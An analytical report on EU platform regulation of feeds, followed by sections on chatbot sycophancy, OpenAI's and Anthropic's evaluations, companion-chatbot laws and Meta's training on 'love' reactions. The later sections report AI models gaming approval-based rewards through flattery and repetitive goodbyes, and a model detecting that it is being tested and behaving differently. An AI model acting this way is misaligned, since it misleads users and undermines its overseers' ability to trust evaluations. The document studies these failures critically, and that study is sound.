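The control group included a boy who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16, Martin reports. His feed had shown him one video after another about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the withheld changes would have saved him, but it shows that testing a safety feature with a holdout group carries a risk, because the people in that group go without the protection. A smaller group, a shorter test or the exclusion of minors would reduce that risk.

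### Auditors chosen and paid by the company

The DSA's rules for auditors resemble those for financial auditors. An auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit. A company can't use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow each of the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

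Critics object that the company still selects the auditor, who may want to be hired again. The company also provides the starting point for the audit, because the Commission's rules require it to describe its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its compliance. An auditor can confirm that TikTok runs dispersion as described without learning much about whether it protects users.

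Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would push people toward less safe sites and create privacy risks. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and judged the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But a negative opinion achieves little by itself. Pornhub could ignore the first one because only regulators can force a change.

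Age verification is also easier to audit than a recommender, because a site either checks ages or does not. To judge a feed, an auditor might create accounts that linger on diet videos, count how many more the feed shows them, and repeat the test with each safeguard switched off. The auditor would still need to decide how many are too many, because the DSA doesn't specify a number.

The Commission has found other gaps in the companies' own assessments. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says TikTok disregarded how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. If that finding holds, four annual cycles did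 little to reduce a risk that Meta had itself identified.

### Data for researchers

Article 40 could reduce the reliance on companies' own measures by letting outside researchers study the data. Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts and view counts. To get non-public data, vetted researchers apply through national regulators, under detailed rules that took effect on October 29, 2025.

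Researchers applying for non-public data must belong to a research organization, have no commercial interest in the work, and be studying systemic risks or the measures against them. They must have a plan for protecting the data and apply separately for each platform. The regulator in the researcher's country can help assess the application, but the regulator where the platform is established makes the decision. For most large platforms, that is the Irish regulator. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't hold the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets.

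Regulators had not approved any researchers' applications for data access by September 16, 2026, more than ten months after the rules took effect. Bruns (2026) reports this in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, an account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. Regulators ask applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval. Applicants also have to guess what data exists, because the catalogs that platforms must publish are still superficial.

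Some caution is reasonable because a record of everything a person has watched can reveal their health, sexuality or politics, and a leak would be serious. Platforms made this argument while the Commission was drafting the rules, although Bruns notes that they regularly sell such data. Strict vetting is easier to justify for individual viewing histories than for the average results of an A/B test, which identify nobody. Researchers have asked for access to such tests, and the results could settle questions that risk reports leave open, such as what happened to TikTok's control group.

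Another dispute is over what "data" covers, because neither the DSA nor the newer rules define it. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms take advantage of this by reading the term narrowly, as aggregated, anonymized numbers in predefined sets. That would exclude much of what humanities and social science researchers work with.

On October 24, 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. Meta disagreed and said it had already improved its tools. TikTok said that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA in conflict with the EU's privacy law.

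### Preliminary findings and final decisions

A case usually starts with requests for information, followed by formal proceedings. If the Commission thinks a company has broken the law, it issues preliminary findings. These are charges, and the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The Commission can then close the case, accept binding commitments from the company, or issue a final decision with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A company that ignores a final decision faces further penalties for each day of delay.

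| Date | Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2024 | TikTok | Rewards for watching videos in the TikTok Lite app | Binding commitments |
| October 24, 2025 | Meta and TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary |
| December 5, 2025 | X | Researchers' access to public data, advertising records, blue checkmarks | Final, €120 million fine |
| February 6, 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary |
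| July 10, 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary |
| July 24, 2026 | TikTok | Minors' accounts | Preliminary |
| November 6, 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the recommender | Preliminary |
| November 30, 2026 | Meta | Reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions | Binding commitments |

The fine on X was the first final decision under the DSA. The Commission imposed it partly because X's terms barred researchers from collecting public data independently. The decision did not concern how X ranks posts, and X has challenged it in the EU's General Court. The Commission fined AliExpress more, €550 million, over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. It has not reached a final decision against any company over addictive design or a recommender system.

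In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation of X to include the feed's switch to a recommender based on Grok, the company's AI model. *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that the Commission is also looking into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

The cases take a long time. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on February 19, 2024, partly over rabbit holes, and took almost 33 months to reach a preliminary finding on them. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts five preliminary findings against TikTok, with no far-reaching consequences so far, and argues that the Commission could already intervene.

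### What the Commission wants changed

In February the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommender. It said TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The article cites a report that TikTok's parent, ByteDance, hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025. The maximum fine on that amount would be about $11 billion.

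The July findings against Meta likewise target infinite scroll and autoplay. According to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026), the Commission found that Meta had not done enough about the risks to users' mental health, including children's. In the other July case, the Commission wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos in its main feed.

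The evidence on breaks supports the Commission's complaint that TikTok's tools are too easy to dismiss. TikTok's limit for teenagers barely reduced their use, while limits that adults chose for themselves and could not easily undo reduced use far more. The case for disabling infinite scroll is less certain. The Commission cites research indicating that such features may lead to compulsive behavior, but its announcement does not estimate how much use would fall without them.

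The November findings concern how TikTok ranks videos. Officials told reporters that, to their knowledge, no regulator had taken such action before, and that they were "addressing a business model." Investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal TikTok documents. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules to show that the problem was repetition rather than any single video.

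The Commission concluded that dispersion was ineffective, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents outsiders from checking how often an ordinary user ends up in a rabbit hole. TikTok has the right to see the evidence, so its full response should be a better test of the findings than its first statement.

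*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, make its controls easier to find, and test its algorithm regularly. This would repair the value function, which goes much further than making a company list its ranking parameters.

How well replacing viewing time with explicit signals would work depends on which signals TikTok uses. Surveys produce few answers, so TikTok would have to predict most of them. Likes are more plentiful, but a person who feels isolated may like videos about isolation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the algorithm serves more of the same whenever a user "scrolls or likes." A "not interested" button with a lasting effect would address the problem more directly, at least for people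 who want to stop seeing such videos.

### New laws on addictive design

Two proposals would write some of these demands into law. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that "addictive design" appears for the first time in the operative part of an EU legislative text. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would ban platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

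The word "solely" could leave a large loophole. In the invented feed with the insulting political post, the insult scored 0.48 and the hiking photo 0.26. The platform could add to each score the predicted chance that a user would call the post worth their time (30% for the insult and 70% for the photo), multiplied by a weight of 0.01. The insult would then score 0.483 and the photo 0.267, so the order would stay the same even though the feed no longer relied solely on engagement. The photo would rank above the insult only if the weight were above 0.55, so a regulator would need to look at the weights, or better, at what children see.

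The second proposal is the Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, 2026. It would replace an older directive on unfair commercial practices and apply to any business that deals with consumers online, not just the largest platforms. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements across the EU, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

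*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the act would let people turn off addictive features. The Commission estimates that the proposed measures together could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. That total, about €30 per EU resident, covers both addictive design and other problems such as subscription traps.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. Hardly any Instagram users hid like counts unless that was the default, which supports the objection. An option to turn off autoplay would probably affect few people unless autoplay were off by default.

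### Measured effects so far

The clearest change to an engagement feature under the DSA was TikTok's withdrawal of a rewards program from the EU. The program, launched in France and Spain in 2024, gave users of the TikTok Lite app points for watching and liking videos. The Commission opened proceedings that April, and TikTok suspended the program. By August, TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw it permanently. Most TikTok users in Europe had never been offered the program.

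Meta's commitments of November 2026 are also binding. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta has four months to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The commitments resolve concerns from the October 2025 findings, but they don't cover researchers' access to data or the ranking of posts.

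Nobody has published a comparison of what people saw in their feeds, how long they stayed or how they felt before and after a feed change that the DSA brought about. Weller told the Hamburg conference that it was still somewhat unclear whether the rules had led to positive outcomes, although the Commission claims progress on transparency, advertising choices and the protection of minors. By then, no access had been approved through the route to non-public data, so it had not enabled any studies.

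The effects are hard to measure, partly because a platform usually makes a legally required change for everyone in the EU at once, leaving no comparison group there. The Commission could ask a company to introduce a required change in randomly chosen regions first, or to keep a small group of adults on the old design for a few months. Either approach would show whether the change helped before the Commission required it of other platforms.

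The cycle now also extends to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, according to its *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026). The main duties apply four months after a company receives notice of its designation, so OpenAI's first risk assessment is due around the end of 2026.

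## What chatbot developers changed after 2025

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, so eager to please that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. This is ChatGPT's best-known failure, and OpenAI's first risk assessment under the DSA will come about 20 months after it. OpenAI published two posts about the failure, which together give an unusually clear account of how the proxy metrics used to train and test a chatbot can make it go wrong.

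### How user ratings helped produce a flatterer

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge it to make its answers look better without improving them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

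OpenAI first trains ChatGPT on large amounts of text, then on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes its own answers, and further training makes highly rated ones more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the model's behavior much as a value function shapes a feed.

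The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

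Two reward changes can each leave an honest answer scoring highest but together put a flattering one ahead. In an invented example, someone asks whether to quit their job to sell an unpromising invention. The main reward scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs reward scores them 0.5 and 0.9. One change gives the thumbs reward 35% of the total weight, and the other adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's score.

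| Changes made | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs reward at 35% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Extra 0.1 for flattery | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.74 |

A team that tested each change separately would see the honest answer win every time. Only the combination makes flattery pay.

### Why the tests approved it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, with generally good results, and in an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched the model.

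The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs ratings. The update had added the same kind of signal to the model's training, and a model that has learned to earn approval should get good ratings.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

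OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help if people tire of flattery, as they tire of clickbait. But some people may keep enjoying it, and a longer test would then still favor flattering models.

### New rules for launches

In its second post, OpenAI announced changes to how it approves models. It committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is an expert's impression. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and describe known limitations when announcing updates.

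These rules apply to the launch decision, where the April failure could have been stopped. They don't remove user ratings from training. In August 2025 OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback, but it didn't explain the new weighting.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that month, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit sycophancy had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI publishes safety reports, called system cards, with new models. Neither the July nor the August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has a section on sycophancy, so readers can't tell from them how the models did on the tests that OpenAI promised to use.

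The August card does include a case that resembles the dilemma of April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that a new default model for ChatGPT did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, with the share of acceptable replies falling from 96.7% to 90.1%. Online experiments with users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate why the two sets of results disagreed.

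This decision had more evidence behind it than in 2025, because the online test measured bad replies rather than approval. The model also scored higher than the version from May. But bad replies of this kind are hard to count in a small test. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. A test covering a million messages would include about 500 such messages, and if the rate of bad replies to them doubled from 1% to 2%, the count would rise from 5 to 10, which could easily be due to chance.

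### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025) is a statement of intent. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplish what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

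Retention is a better proxy than minutes of use for a tool that is supposed to save time. If someone gets a lab result explained in two minutes and comes back the following week, the tool has probably served them well. But retention would also count a lonely person who returns every night for reassurance as a greater success. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, which a count of returning users can't detect.

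In the same post, OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Users see a pop-up asking whether it is a good time to stop, with two buttons, one of them labeled "Keep chatting." They don't have to set up the reminders, as they do with Instagram's Take a Break, but can dismiss them just as easily. OpenAI listed the reminders among its safeguards again that October but did not report how many people stopped.

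OpenAI also said that if someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of giving an answer. This change conflicts more directly with seeking immediate approval, because a user who wanted to be told they were right might give such a response a thumbs-down.

### Distress and emotional reliance

Later in 2025 OpenAI began publishing figures on how often conversations show signs of serious trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% talk explicitly about possible suicidal plans or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company warns that such rare events are hard to measure. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people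 used ChatGPT each week by September 2026. If 0.15% of them still showed signs of heightened attachment, that would be more than 1.5 million people.

More than 170 clinicians helped with OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI then trained the model on detailed guides to good and bad behavior. It taught ChatGPT, for example, to encourage contact with other people when a user says they prefer talking to an AI.

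OpenAI measured the result in three ways. The first and last columns compare the new model with the August version of GPT-5, and the middle column compares it with GPT-4o.

| Topic | Undesired replies in real use | Undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | −65% | −39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | −52% | 77% → 91% |
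| Emotional reliance | About −80% | −42% | 50% → 97% |

The automated tests show the largest gains on emotional reliance. More exact scores in OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card imply that unacceptable replies fell by about 95%, compared with 42% in the clinicians' ratings. The different baselines are unlikely to explain the gap, because OpenAI had already described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. A more likely reason is that OpenAI graded the model against guides it had written and trained the model to follow, whereas the clinicians could object to a reply that followed the guides.

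The clinicians' ratings have limits too. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 71 to 77% of the time, and random disagreement makes a real improvement look smaller. They also rated deliberately difficult conversations, so their figures are weak evidence about ordinary ones. Still, all three measures show a substantial improvement, and the clinicians' figures are probably the most reliable estimate of its size.

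Long conversations need separate tests because a model can start well and gradually become less reliable. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. It later added summaries that carry forward signs of danger from earlier messages. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in how much users liked responses written with and without these summaries, which suggests that at least some safeguards don't reduce user approval.

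### How recent models score

OpenAI now tests reliance with simulated users, using software that plays a person in distress and adapts to each reply, so the conversation can develop in ways a fixed script would not allow. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares five generations of its reasoning models.

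| Model | Emotional reliance | Mental health | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 75.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 82.0% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 99.1% | 85.6% |

Scores rose through GPT-5.4 and then fell sharply with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, scores recovered on mental health but not on self-harm. A good result for one model doesn't guarantee a good result for the next, which is a strong reason to run these tests before every launch.

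At a score of 95% per message, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64% chance of containing at least one violation if violations were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because bad replies tend to cluster in the same conversations. Ordinary conversations also go wrong far less often than the simulated ones, because the simulated users are designed to provoke failures.

To estimate how a new model will behave in ordinary use, OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow it to learn from their data, has the model rewrite the last reply, and checks the result with software. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this method predicted that mental health violations would fall from about 0.03% of replies to 0.02%. The method covers topics people really talk about, but it replaces only the last reply, so it can't show whether the conversation would have gone worse if the new model had written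 the earlier replies too. Tests with simulated users can show that, but their conversations are less typical.

OpenAI first published separate tests for teenage users in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies to 80.8% of difficult prompts related to eating disorders, up from 63.5% for the previous default model. On emotional reliance it scored 92.1%, slightly below the previous model's 93.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for teenagers, including emotional reliance. OpenAI attributes the model's greater consistency to building rules for minors into its later training. The company trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with users OpenAI believes are under 18, or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships.

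Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also regularly tests for sycophancy, which it describes as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. Correcting for sycophancy can go too far. Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Needless discouragement can serve users as badly as undeserved praise, and a company that tracked only sycophancy would have missed the increase.

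Progress on user well-being is less clear for Anthropic's larger models. Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 across a group of tests that included well-being. It described Claude Mythos 5.1's results on a similar group as mixed compared with Mythos 5's. Both summaries cover several kinds of safety, so they don't show whether well-being itself improved.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mentioned that it might be under evaluation significantly more often than earlier models' outputs did, and its internal activity appeared to differ between tests and real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behavior. If those effects grow, a model could score low on sycophancy partly because it recognizes the test.

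### What outsiders can check

Nearly all of these measurements come from the companies that built the models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbots' behavior, argues that apart from a few public reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, little is known about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users or how they affect people's beliefs and mental health. An auditor can send a chatbot the same difficult messages that a company does, but only the company can see how often real users send them.

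In September 2026, OpenAI released part of its own method as MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, and outsiders can use it to test other companies' models. But OpenAI chose what it tests, and it will become less informative once developers start training toward it.

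Parties to lawsuits have made claims about the safety of OpenAI's models. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that, in the case of a US teenager who died, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* cites an argument made in legal filings that GPT-5's system card reveals inadequate testing for the behavior that could lead to such tragedies.

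### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model at the center of the April episode, with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It also made GPT-5 warmer and said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That may be several hundred thousand people, and many other users had no access to the model. The objections to its removal are a problem for any plan to fix chatbots by asking users what they value, because the people objecting had thought about what they wanted, rather than clicking on impulse, and were willing to pay for it.

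Their preference for GPT-4o doesn't show that it was good for them or that they were all dependent on it. A person can value a warm tone without wanting false praise. OpenAI has tried to separate the two by letting users choose a friendlier style while training the model not to endorse whatever they say. Testing for sycophancy at each style setting could show how well warmth and agreement can be separated.

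### Limits for minors and companion laws

In October 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. Families of teenagers had sued the company. A ban can work even if the characters aren't trained to behave well in every conversation, but the company has to identify which users are minors.

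Meta restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers after a Reuters investigation in August 2025 found that internal guidelines had permitted romantic conversations with children. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version with parental controls was ready. Teenagers could still use its general assistant.

California made some protections mandatory with SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers "companion chatbots," systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That definition could include a general assistant, but the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three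 hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The three-hour interval is long enough that a teenager who chats for two hours and 50 minutes every evening might never see a reminder. Meta's settlement with the states, by contrast, requires a first pause after an hour.

An earlier version of the California bill would have addressed the cause more directly by restricting unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive engagement, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. The final law therefore leaves companies free to train companion chatbots to retain users. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a human, and it applies to adults as well as minors.

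### Advertising and usage targets

While OpenAI was working to reduce users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, it was also trying to increase use. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told staff in October that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The company aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The newspaper also reported that the April 2025 update had won its A/B test partly because users who received it were more likely to return each day.

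A usage target gives every team a reason to prefer the version that people return to, and flattery is one of the easier ways to bring them back. Such a target doesn't necessarily lead to sycophancy, because a team can also reach it by making answers more accurate. The rule that behavior problems can block a launch matters most when a company has set a usage target.

Advertising adds to the pressure to prolong conversations, because longer conversations with ads can bring in more money. Under a fixed subscription fee, each message adds to OpenAI's computing costs. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that ads would not influence answers, that it would not show them to users it believed were under 18, and that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

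Keeping ads out of the answers prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove the incentive to prolong conversations. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026 when it promised to keep Claude free of ads. It had a commercial interest in saying so, since it earns its money from subscriptions and business customers. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, in most countries, to choose the ads and posts they see on its other apps, so a chat can earn Meta money without containing an ad.

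## Carrying feed remedies over to assistants trained on user feedback

Users of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of the assistant to earn more of these "love" reactions and tested them on real users. Companies have long optimized feeds for likes in much the same way, so this experiment is a good case for trying out the feed remedies.

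Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, often from a user ending a chat on a warm note. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more closely linked to retention. New users whose share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. The heart was therefore a proxy for retention, which is itself a proxy. The link is only a correlation, and cheerful people may both give more hearts and come back more often.

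Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had received one. Across ten versions of the assistant that Meta had not tuned for hearts, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts.

Meta then trained three assistants that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for all three assistants. In a live A/B test, each assistant answered at least a million prompts.

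| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, so they indicate that the replies got worse more reliably than they measure the loss to users.

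The version with the highest weight used sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!" too often, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was continuing the conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart.

But the goodbyes explain little of the gain. For every million replies, the 0.3 version received about 280 more hearts than the baseline, and about 20,800 more of its replies contained "bye". If a "bye" raises a reply's chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, the extra goodbyes account for only about 21 of the 280 hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the more positive tone that Han and colleagues also found. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Removing the goodbyes would have fixed the obvious fault but left most of the change in place.

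### What users approve of

People approve of a cheerful tone, which is harmless in itself, but they also approve of being told they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. Those who got the sycophantic one rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

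Many people still prefer a sycophantic chatbot when they can compare it with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

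Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that making an assistant more sycophantic can also fail to raise its user ratings. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured its accuracy on factual questions when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree as much as possible. About 400 people then used these versions, or a mildly sycophantic one, to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default.

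The study had only about 50 people per version in each task, so it could have missed modest differences. If the result holds, training on approval gives developers little reason to make today's models more flattering, but penalizes them for making the models more candid.

Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions and value judgments. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, involving distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up at above-average rates. Subject matter may explain part of this difference, because these conversations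 are concentrated in areas such as relationships, where people may give higher ratings anyway.

### Turning down the weight

Meta's experiment already included the limits developers usually put on a reward. Training included a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, and even the highest weight on hearts was less than half the weight on helpfulness. Reducing the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 kept about a third of the gain in hearts and avoided three-quarters of the loss in helpfulness, but about 60% of the increase in goodbyes remained. Han and colleagues consider the 0.1 version a healthy balance and saw no repetitive goodbyes in it, although "bye" appeared nearly three times as often as in the baseline.

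They suggest a stricter design for future work, in which hearts count only if a reply is already helpful enough. Suppose a useful reply scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, while a warm but thin one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, the thin reply gets the higher total once the weight on hearts exceeds 0.2. Requiring a helpfulness score of at least 0.7 would rule out the thin reply at any weight on hearts.

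This rule would probably have prevented many of the pointless goodbyes. It would do less to reduce sycophancy, because two replies can pass the helpfulness threshold and the more flattering one would then score higher on hearts. It also relies on a helpfulness model trained on ratings from people, who may like agreement too.

### Asking again once the consequences are known

Feeds get a better signal than clicks by asking people whether a post was worth their time. For an assistant that gives advice, the timing of the question matters more, because someone who has just received bad advice may not yet know it was bad. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that delays the rating until after the outcome.

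The main example is a shopping assistant that can see product details hidden from the customer. A simulated customer asks for, say, a television with 8K resolution, hears the assistant's advice and decides what to buy. In ordinary training, the customer then rates the conversation. In hindsight training, a second model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K, before the customer gives a rating. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

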